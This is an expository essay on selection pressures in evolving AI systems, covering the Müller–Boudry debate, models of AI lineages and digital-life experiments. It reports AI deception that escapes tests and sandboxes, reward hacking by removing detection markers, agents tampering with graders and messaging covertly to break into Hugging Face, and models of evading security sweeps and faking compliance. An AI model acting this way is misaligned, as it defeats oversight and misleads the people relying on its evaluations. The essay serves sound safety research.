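Müller and colleagues argue that domestication stayed safe because breeders mostly selected traits that do not help an animal escape human management, such as higher milk yield in cows. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and people control other species largely because they have more of it. If so, breeding AI systems could gradually remove that advantage.

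Boudry replies that people have bred chess computers for this kind of capacity for decades, and that the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. In his view, intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Someone would have to program that wish, or it would have to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers only briefly that usefulness and controllability are in tension.

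The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose moves, and greater skill gives it no new way to affect its own copying. An agent that writes software and rents servers could use the same skills that make it useful to get around a restriction. On the other side, breeders selected for calmness as well as for milk and fruit, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research itself says that thousands of years of breeding made domestic species more controllable. Developers can likewise select for obedience and intelligence together. Whether they would succeed depends on how strongly the two traits are linked.

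*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) shows how such a link can work. The experiment set up markets of twenty agents that answered arithmetic problems. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and their prompts were altered copies of a successful agent's. One market charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, but did not penalise mistakes. Over 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, as intended, but accuracy also fell from 37% to 10%. Prompts near the end included "You are a silent calculator". In a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%.

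Nobody told the agents how they earned money, so they could not have planned this. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%, though the change varied too much across runs to be statistically significant. Rewriting prompts therefore does not explain the collapse on its own.

The result supports Müller and colleagues on the one point that selecting for one trait, under rules that people wrote, can shift another trait that nobody selected. But Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they already knew were linked. Language models calculate better when they write out their working. Nobody in the dispute has offered comparable evidence that more intelligent models are harder to control.

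### What tests of behaviour can miss

Developers judge a model mainly by what it does, because they cannot fully understand its internal workings. Müller and colleagues call this "phenotypic" evaluation, after the biological term for an organism's observable traits, and warn that it may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that early animal breeders knew no genetics either, a point he and Friederich had already made about opaque systems.

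A simple calculation supports Müller and colleagues here. If a fault appears once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a billion uses after release would produce about a thousand failures. Dog breeders could tolerate odds like these because one dog can do only limited damage. An AI system that manages a power grid or writes security software could do far more, and every copy would have the same fault.

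Deception would make testing harder still. Müller and colleagues wrote in their April paper that models already deceive people and can keep hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour despite ordinary safety measures. Boudry objects that they gave no reference for this. He argues that language models learn from human writing, so a model in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story, just as it will declare its love in a romance. He also cites Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

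In July the authors replied that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that a system could use this leverage to gain the ability to reproduce. Boudry still holds that a language model gains nothing by deceiving and so only appears to deceive.

That may be a sound point about motives, but a model that behaves well only in tests misleads the examiner whether it is scheming or playing a part. Better scores on alignment tests have the same weakness, since they also measure behaviour under examination. A commentary in The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) raises a related doubt about the authors' safeguards. If evolved systems are prone to deception, one might behave well in a sandbox (a closed test environment) until its makers release it.

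### Antibiotics and imperfect containment

When a patient takes an antibiotic, resistant bacteria are the most likely to survive, and their descendants take over. Müller and colleagues expect that any attempt to control evolving AI that is less than fully effective will likewise select for the ability to evade it. Boudry agrees that this would happen to AI systems reproducing in the wild, and that they would probably be very hard to eliminate completely.

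Suppose that a million copies of an AI agent are running on other people's computers without permission, and that one is a variant that is harder to detect. Between security sweeps, every copy makes one more copy of itself. Each sweep removes 90% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. The ordinary population shrinks to a fifth of its size each round (2 × 0.1 = 0.2), while the evasive population stays the same size (2 × 0.5 = 1).

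| Sweeps | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 66% |

These figures are averages, so they can include half a copy. After nine sweeps most of the survivors are evasive, as the antibiotics comparison predicts, but the population has shrunk from a million to one or two. If each sweep caught 60% of the evasive copies instead of 50%, they would die out as well. Control can therefore be imperfect, as long as it removes every variant faster than that variant can reproduce, and does so before a better one appears. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone, but smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated, so the calculation is not very reassuring.

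Trying to wipe out self-copying AI may also not always be the best response. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* says experience in farming suggests that pesticides keep working for longer if farmers use them to contain pests instead of trying to eradicate them, perhaps partly because the surviving ordinary pests compete with the resistant ones. In medicine, the paper found that containment could help in some situations but would fail sooner than standard treatment in others. For self-copying AI, containment would mean leaving some easily caught agents running so that they used up computers that evasive ones might otherwise occupy. That policy would be strange, and risky if the tolerated agents could also change.

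The comparison applies only once AI systems reproduce and pass on their changes. If only one company can copy a model and that company finds a fault in it, the company can withdraw every copy, including any that are good at hiding the fault.

### The record of computer viruses

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest thing to AI in the wild. Some change their own code to escape detection. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, but defenders catch up long before it reaches every computer, and decades of this contest have not produced a truly catastrophic outcome. He expects the same with escaped AI, as docile systems hunt down the dangerous ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks people would face extinction only if a rogue system improved itself so quickly that no one had time to respond.

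However, most computer viruses do not evolve. When defenders block one, a person has to write a better version. The record is therefore better evidence about a contest between human programmers than about software that improves as it spreads. Müller and colleagues expect evolving AI to move much faster than that human contest. In July they also cited an assessment of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as evidence that capabilities are growing at "an alarming rate". Better AI will help defenders too, so the outcome depends partly on how quickly people install the fixes it suggests.

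A parasite can also kill a large part of a population without driving it to extinction. Boudry mentions an exception to the rule about hosts and prey, which is that early humans drove several large animal species to extinction. He thinks this precedent does not apply to escaped AI, because it would have to compete with tame AI and not only with slower, less intelligent creatures.

### Wuhan and the precautionary principle

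Müller and colleagues asked in their paper whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", after the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. Boudry rejected the comparison, arguing that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI for its entire history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant something else. They wrote that all the conceivable ways new diseases could come from animals were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them.

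Boudry doubts that most virologists would agree. Before 2020, many epidemiologists thought influenza was the most likely source of a pandemic, and no one could have listed the mutations that made the new virus so harmful. A ban on markets selling exotic animals would have reduced the risk without removing it. The revised comparison supports acting early but no longer indicates how close AI is to evolving in the wild.

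The authors base their case for acting early on the precautionary principle as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They go further, arguing that because the possibilities include the collapse of human society, people should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that their intuition and Hendrycks's both point to the need for immediate regulation. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because their argument draws on Hendrycks's.

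Boudry answers with cases in which precaution did harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. Bans on Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to supply vitamin A, left children blind or stunted. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. Still, he grants that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks. He also doubts whether machine learning experts are the right people to judge what AI systems would want and would rather hear from biologists and psychologists, although two of the three authors are biologists.

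How much the principle matters depends on the measure. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would block few legitimate uses. But the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the authors want centralised human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would end the release of open-weight models, which many companies and researchers rely on. The Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, so such a proposal would need an estimate of the risk as well as a description of the worst case.

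### Measuring evolvability

A regulator who accepted the distinction between breeding and open selection would still need to know when a system had moved from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published eight days after the authors' reply, propose that developers assess five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without help;
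- whether its prompts, memories, code or other parts persist in later versions;
- how it can vary, for example by rewriting itself, fine-tuning or merging with other models;
- what selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, user engagement, profit or success at evading controls;
- what it can reach in the outside world, including web browsers, cloud computing and robots.

The list addresses whether a system can become a lineage. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. An assessment of the underlying model alone would miss these changes. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, modules and merged models, much as breeders keep pedigrees. They would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and require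 every variant to carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. Before release, each system would have to pass shutdown tests fixed in advance, under conditions unlike those of its training.

Most of these are rules that a system either meets or breaks, and the letter gives no numerical thresholds. A threshold from epidemiology would suit the first property. The reproduction number of a disease is the average number of people each infected person infects. The equivalent for AI would be the average number of copies that each running copy makes without human approval before it stops. If this number is below one, the lineage dies out, and if it is above one, the lineage tends to grow until it runs short of computers or people remove it. In the calculation about security sweeps, the number is 0.2 per round for ordinary copies and exactly 1 for evasive ones.

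### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that a different transition is possible, in which people and AI come to depend on each other so closely that selection acts on the combination. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this with the merger of two microbes that produced the complex cell. Such an individual would need heredity of its own, so a child would have to inherit a particular AI along with its parents' genes. In an earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey described one way this could happen, with the contents of the parents' AI devices copied to their children's devices. Selection would also require some combinations to leave more children than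 others because of their AI. Today millions of people share the same few models and can switch at will, so there is little reason to expect children to resemble their parents in the AI they use.

### What would settle the dispute

Boudry and the three authors agree that open selection among self-replicating AI systems would be dangerous and that governments should ban their release. Boudry thinks it plausible that such systems will one day escape, by accident or through malice. The two sides disagree about how soon this could happen, whether people could contain the result, and whether breeding for intelligence makes it more likely.

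The evidence on timing has already shifted. The April paper acknowledged that no known agent could fully replicate itself, according to The Brighter Side of News. In July, Müller and colleagues cited tests in which AI systems had copied themselves, sometimes by breaking into other computers, but conceded that this was not yet a consequence of evolution. The decisive observation would be a lineage outside the laboratory whose members copy themselves for many generations, survive attempts to remove them, and become harder to detect because the evasive variants leave more descendants. If capable agents were common for years but escaped copies always died out within a few generations, Boudry's view would look much stronger.

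An experiment could test the claim about intelligence sooner. Researchers could breed one population of agents only for success at difficult tasks and choose the parents in another at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their neutral condition. They could then measure how often agents in each population obeyed an order to stop, using tests not used for selection. If obedience fell in the first population but not in the second, breeding for intelligence would have weakened control without anyone selecting for disobedience.

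## Mathematical models of AI lineages

Neither Hendrycks nor his critics estimated how strongly competition would select for deception or obedience. Biologists have had equations for selection since the 1930s, but most describe genes that change randomly and in small steps. An AI system that designs its own successor could change everything about that successor in one step. Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts the biologists' model to allow such jumps. Lo and Zhao later asked how much faster a population adapts once its members can learn and experiment.

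### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. For a trait z, such as a model's accuracy,

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) ÷ f̄ + Σ x*(z′ − z).

The left side is the change in the average of the trait z from one generation to the next. On the right, f is fitness and f̄ is mean fitness. Cov(f, z) is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, so the first term is the effect of selection. In the second term, z′ is the average trait among the offspring of one type of parent, x* is that type's share of the population after selection, and Σ is the sum over all types. This term, which biologists call transmission, covers mutation and anything else that makes offspring differ from their parents.

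The trait can be fitness itself. If every offspring is exactly as fit as its parent, the second term disappears. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, a measure of how much fitness differs across the population. What remains is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930:

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness.

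Without mutation, each round of selection changes mean fitness by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls. If three equally common types have fitness 1, 2 and 3, their mean fitness is 2 and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67. After one round of selection, the types make up one sixth, two sixths and three sixths of the population. Mean fitness is then 2.33, an increase of 0.67 ÷ 2.

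| Rounds | Fitness 1 | Fitness 2 | Fitness 3 | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 2.33 |
| 2 | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% | 2.57 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 88.0% | 2.88 |

The mean rises more slowly as the fittest type takes over. It can never pass 3, because selection creates no new types. *The purpose of adaptation* treats Fisher's theorem as the formal basis for the idea that organisms seem to be trying to maximise their fitness.

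Transmission can outweigh the gain from selection. Suppose that the offspring of every type are on average 0.5 less fit than their parents. Selection still adds 0.33 in the first round, but mean fitness falls from 2 to 1.83. *Price's equation made clear* points out that the equation does not settle in advance whether the selection term or the transmission term is larger. The equation is an exact accounting of change, and *Causal attribution by the chain rule* derives it from an elementary rule that applies equally to learning and economics. It therefore holds for AI models too, but it cannot be used to make predictions until someone works out how offspring will differ from their parents.

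### Programs that design their successors

Even in biology, random mutation can cause the fittest organisms to lose out to less fit ones. If fitness is height in a landscape where organisms with similar genes stand close together, mutation soon moves offspring born on a narrow peak to lower ground, while those born on a broad plateau mostly stay at the same height. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth rate of a population around one peak. If mutation affects two traits, a peak of height 3 that is only as wide as a typical mutation supports growth by a factor of about 1.15 per generation. A peak of height 2 that is ten times as wide supports a factor of about 1.81, so the population on the lower peak wins. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

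In models of biological evolution, populations settle into a balance between selection, which raises fitness, and mutation, which lowers it. This balance is possible because DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible. Harris expects no such balance when programs design programs, and so models them as a tree. A single program at the root proposes successors, which propose successors of their own. Branches never rejoin or lead back to an earlier program because there are so many possible programs. The number of programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all would crash or do nothing, but the few that worked could be very different from their parents, and a lineage would almost never reach the same one twice.

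In this model, people control a program's fitness, which is the amount of compute they allocate to its descendants. The program's code and the computer it runs on determine which successors it proposes, and people can only decide whether to run them. For example, if a program with fitness 3 proposes design A two thirds of the time and design B one third of the time, A gets two units of compute and B gets one, even if B would have been the better choice.

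This is still breeding, since people control reproduction, but they have less control than a dog breeder, who can choose which parents to cross. The self-modifying agents of *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), which all descend from a single coding agent, are a working example that roughly fits this description. In practice, people also have some influence over the proposals, because they choose the language model that writes the changes and can edit its code. Harris adds that people control computing resources for now, which leaves open what happens if they lose that control.

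### Lineage exponents

A program can win a lot of compute and still leave successors that fail. Harris therefore measures success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which all of a program's descendants together grow per generation in the long run. If f̄₁, f̄₂ and so on are the mean fitness of the lineage in each generation, then

lineage exponent = limit of (f̄₁ × f̄₂ × … × f̄ₜ)^(1/t) as t grows.

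This is a geometric mean, so low-fitness generations lower it more than they would an ordinary average. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an ordinary average of 2.5 but a lineage exponent of 2. After ten generations it has grown 1,024-fold, while a lineage with a steady fitness of 2.1 has grown 1,668-fold.

The lineage exponent can stay the same or fall from parent to child, but it never rises, because the parent's lineage includes the child's. In one example, every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The root has fitness 1, the first step changes fitness by a half, the next by a quarter, and so on. Fitness can therefore approach but never reach 2, which is the root's lineage exponent. If a program's first step lowers its fitness, its descendants' fitness can only approach 1, so its lineage shrinks to a negligible share, however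 many offspring it has at first.

Developers of self-improving agents have run into the same problem. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. Their system therefore scores an agent by the performance of its descendants. This score is only an estimate, whereas the lineage exponent cannot be observed because it is a limit over infinitely many generations.

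Fitness can also fall indefinitely. Harris shows this with a tree in which each program proposes exactly one successor and fitness halves at every step, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. Because only one type of program exists at any time, the variance in fitness is zero and selection has no effect. In the Price equation, the whole change comes from transmission. Harris notes that a temporary drop in fitness might be a necessary step towards later success, which could explain why a capable system would design worse successors.

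### Locked copies

Fitness does converge to its maximum if enough copies of old designs survive, a condition Harris calls η-locking. At least a fixed fraction η of every program's successors must be locked copies, which have the same fitness as the original and produce only more locked copies. The table adds 10% locking to the line in which fitness halves at every step.

| Generation | Mean fitness without locking | Mean fitness with 10% locking |
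|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

Copies of the root keep reproducing at the original rate while all the later designs dwindle, so mean fitness drops and then recovers, but only to 1. Locking makes a population keep the best design it has produced, and in this population no later design was better than the root.

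The general proof follows the same logic. Suppose the highest fitness any program can reach is 10 and η is 10%. A program with fitness 10 leaves at most nine unlocked successors, while its locked copies multiply tenfold in every generation. Locked copies of the best designs therefore outgrow everything else and eventually make up nearly the whole population, so few programs still design anything new.

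A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires only that a fraction η of successors be at least as fit as their parent. Long-run growth is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness, but mean fitness may keep fluctuating. Even locking is not enough if fitness has no upper limit. A new program could then be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and if η is 10%, almost 90% of those offspring could be useless. This could happen repeatedly. Harris concludes that keeping fitness bounded may help, which people could do by capping the compute that any program's descendants receive.

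AI systems could meet the locking condition more easily than animals, because computers copy files almost perfectly. The Darwin Gödel Machine also protects old designs by keeping an archive of all its agents. Unlike a locked copy, however, an archived agent can become the parent of new variants. It is harder to guarantee that a copy's fitness will stay the same. A coding agent that people valued for one programming language loses fitness when they switch to another, even if its code has not changed.

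### Benefit and deception

People may give compute to programs that do not benefit them. Harris lets programs with the same fitness differ in how much they benefit people, and adds up the benefits of all running programs. With η-locking and bounded fitness, the expected benefit converges to the average benefit of programs with maximum fitness, if that average changes smoothly with fitness and has limits in both directions.

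That average could be low even if benefit and fitness rise together over most of the range. Suppose benefit equals fitness up to a fitness of 6, then falls by one for each further unit because programs gain the extra compute by keeping people hooked. Selection still moves the population to a fitness of 10, where the benefit is only 2.

The result also fails if one program can do unlimited damage. Programs with very low fitness may become extremely rare, but if a single one could cause a catastrophe, the expected benefit can still be hugely negative. Müller and colleagues raised the same kind of problem when they warned that tests of behaviour may miss rare disasters.

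Harris models deception by giving it a separate contribution to fitness:

fitness = contribution of capability + contribution of deception.

Programs inherit the two traits independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. If capability can add up to 6 to a program's fitness and deception up to 4, only a program with the maximum of both reaches 10. Under η-locking, the population converges on that combination. An equally capable but honest program has a fitness of 6. If the deceptive programs start as 1% of a population and the rest are these honest programs, the deceptive ones make up 63% after ten generations.

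This makes Hendrycks's warning about deception precise, but the conclusion depends on deception adding to fitness. If evaluators caught and punished deception often enough, it would reduce fitness and, by the same theorem, selection would favour honesty. Harris gives no evidence about which is the case. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since a more capable program would probably be better at deceiving.

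### Rewarding results instead of impressions

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective task performance instead of human judgment. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators, though they might still score well without doing what the test's designers wanted (reward hacking).

The proposal works best where software can check an answer completely. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The agents then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, so flattery cannot help a proof pass.

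Most tests are easier to cheat on. One descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to stop falsely claiming that it had used tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect such claims. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a larger case, an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks. An independent investigation found that the agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Fooling a grading system also misleads the people who rely on the grades. The paper also cites an experiment in which models that had learned to exploit coding tests later behaved badly in unrelated safety tests.

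Another weakness of task scores is that they leave out conduct. Brennan and colleagues model a lineage whose members must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule. If the environment rewards only the task, selection favours members that always choose it. Suppose instead that the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and that only members that made the rewarded choice reproduce. A lineage that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its members choose the task and 20% choose the rule, even though each member then has only a 68% chance of making the rewarded choice.

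Harris's proposal would remove one reason for selection to favour systems that deceive people. To produce well-behaved systems, the tests would also have to score conduct, which is much harder to do without human judgment.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

Harris keeps each program's fitness fixed. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao study what happens when conditions change and the best behaviour changes with them. Only one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and members that chose the other leave no offspring. As in the example with the rule, a lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing an action matches how often that action succeeds. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by having a different mix its growth regret:

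regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)),

where p is how often the first action succeeds and f is the share of members that choose it. In their main example, p suddenly rises from 40% to 60%. Nearly everyone still chooses the first action 40% of the time, which costs them about 8% of their growth per generation. One individual in 10,000 already has the right mix.

Under Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its behaviour and only the shares change. Lamarckian evolution is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life. In each generation, badly adapted members learn, closing 10% of the gap to the best behaviour, and their offspring inherit the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, agents also create variants of themselves before they learn. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to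 half, and an outside evaluator picks the best variant. The table gives the average number of generations needed to cut regret to a given fraction of its starting value.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The Darwinian population adapts slowly mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. With its growth advantage, that lineage needs about 114 generations to become 10,000 times larger relative to the rest of the population. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. If no individual had the right behaviour at the start, the population would never adapt, because the model has no mutation. Lamarckian evolution avoids the delay because the majority can improve instead of being replaced by a rare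 lineage.

This ranking holds only if learning is fast enough. In the example, members must close at least 7.8% of the gap per generation for Lamarckian evolution to have the higher long-run rate. If they close only 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to cut regret to 1%, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution. Extra variants also bring diminishing gains. Going from one variant to five saves about two generations, but going from five to twenty saves less than half a generation. If each variant used limited resources, an agent would therefore stop adding them at some point, and it would try fewer on harder problems, where each one achieves less.

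These results support Müller and colleagues' expectation that AI could evolve faster than animals because it can pass on what it learns. But Lo and Zhao assume that every variant is an improvement, so search can only help. Harris does not, and in his single-line example every new design is worse than the last. The advantage of agent-directed evolution would be smaller if many variants were harmful and the evaluator sometimes picked one. Lo and Zhao also count generations instead of time, and a generation with many variants may take longer unless the agent can test them in parallel.

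Lo and Zhao consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agents approach that target as quickly as they would the right one, and adding variants only speeds this up. Their scores keep improving while their true regret settles above zero. Natural selection eventually corrects the error because it depends on actual reproduction, but this can take a very long time if the error is small. Suppose the right share is 60% and the evaluator's target is 55%. A correctly adapted lineage that starts as one in 10,000 would need roughly 1,800 generations to become as common as the one following the evaluator. If a generation lasted a month, that would be 150 years.

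### Communication and human responses

AI systems do not communicate in either model. Harris also leaves out coalitions between lineages and does not let programs adjust how they design their successors in response to what others are doing. Separate lineages cannot exchange code either, although *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) already combines coding agents from different lineages. In Lo and Zhao's comparison, learning never becomes more effective, so a system cannot get better at improving itself.

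OpenAI's evaluation suggests that communication between agents could matter a lot. According to Brennan and colleagues, the agents discovered an internal store of software packages that they could all reach, and used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Through a channel like this, a trick can spread even if the agent that discovered it leaves no descendants.

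The models also leave out how people would respond. Lo and Zhao include this in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, where some AI systems spend resources on helping people and others put everything into their own growth. Occasionally a failure hits every copy in a lineage, and people decide which systems to restore. Suppose that failures occur in 2% of generations, that helping reduces a system's growth by 5%, and that systems cannot restore themselves. If people restore only the helpful systems, selection favours lineages that help 40% of the time. If people choose correctly only 80% of the time, selection favours helping about 7% of the time, and below about 78% accuracy it favours never helping.

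People can also penalize seemingly selfish systems by giving them less compute. Lo and Zhao compare four inherited strategies for dealing with such a penalty. In their example, evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. Real compliance reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking compliance by 15%, and escaping control by 20%. The table gives the growth of systems using each strategy as a fraction of their growth without these reductions or penalties.

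| Reduction for systems judged selfish | Selfish | Compliant | Only appears compliant | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliant systems do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, selfish systems do better. Above it, systems that pretend to comply do better, because evaluators wrongly punish some compliant systems but never punish convincing pretenders. This complicates Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs, which people bred for docility by removing aggressive animals. However, if evaluators misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, even the harshest penalty would favour compliance.

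The effect of control may not last if the penalties end and people no longer favour helpful systems when restoring them. Lo and Zhao calculate that, under these conditions, if helping reduces growth by 5%, a fully helpful lineage's size relative to a selfish one falls to about 8% of its initial value within 50 AI generations.

Even in this model, systems inherit the tendency to pretend, and none works out what its evaluators want. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection and deliberately change their behaviour, or influence the institutions that control them. A program's fitness would then depend on how well it predicted people's responses, and people would adjust their rules as they learned how it behaved. Harris suggests that later models could draw on evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's success depends on the strategies others use.

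## Experiments with evolving programs

Harris, like Lo and Zhao, decided in advance which traits would raise fitness in the models. Researchers who experiment with self-copying programs decide less in advance. They write the rules of a small digital world and let programs compete in it for memory and processor time, often without knowing what will spread. Müller and colleagues cite one of these worlds, Tierra, as evidence that open selection produces cheating and parasitism.

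### Tierra and its parasites

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer on which programs copy themselves, mutate and die. Its memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and each program gets regular turns on the processor. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that have made the most errors. No one scores the programs, so a variant spreads only by leaving more copies than its competitors.

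Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing but reproduce. It locates the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. Then it copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as a separate program. This takes 839 steps the first time. After about 400,000 steps, roughly 375 copies fill the memory and the reaper starts removing programs.

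Ray also built errors into the machine. It flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error. It also flips bits at random throughout memory and occasionally executes an instruction wrongly, for example by adding two instead of one.

In Tierra, a single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor program uses the pattern 1110 to mark its end and 1100 to mark the start of its copying routine. If an error changes the second pattern into the first, the program finds a false end marker and calculates its length as 45 instructions. It then produces offspring of that length, which have no copying routine. Tierra stops programs from writing over each other but lets them read and run each other's code, so the short program copies itself with a neighbour's routine.

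Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. They did their hosts no direct harm, but they competed better for space because they had little more than half as much code to copy. When hosts became scarce, parasites could no longer find a copying routine nearby, so they made errors and died, and the hosts recovered. Over about a billion steps, Ray saw a series of further types appear.

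| Type | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Can live off the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself and takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Can reproduce only next to a similar program |
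| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and intercepts control as it passes |

The hyper-parasite is as long as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which copies the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were closely related, and some evolved to depend on each other, which let them become 24% shorter than the ancestor. Cheaters then exploited that dependence.

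Ray's rules made parasitism possible and gave short programs an advantage, though he did not select for parasites. He studied these interactions in detail only in worlds that favoured short programs. When he allotted processor time in proportion to program length, so that length made no difference, programs of 400 to 800 instructions eventually took over. In one run that favoured long programs, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

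Parasites also helped keep the population diverse. Ray put 20 sizes of host program together and switched off mutation. After 30 million steps, only eight sizes were left. When he repeated the run with a parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, survived for 35 million steps. Selection made the programs up to 5.75 times as efficient within a few hours, according to Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. One lineage evolved a technique that human programmers also use, repeating the useful steps inside a loop so that the program spends less time checking whether it has finished.

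### How complex functions evolved in Avida

Avida, a later system of the same kind, can also reward programs for useful work. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how complicated abilities evolve. The ancestral program had 50 instructions, 15 of which it needed to reproduce, and each population had room for 3,600 programs. At the experiment's error rates, about 80% of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

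Programs earned extra processor time by performing logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The simplest operations doubled a program's processor time, while the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match.

After almost 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations could perform EQU. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it, even though they produced more variants on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). When Lenski and colleagues stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler operations, 34% of populations still evolved EQU, so no particular simpler operation was essential.

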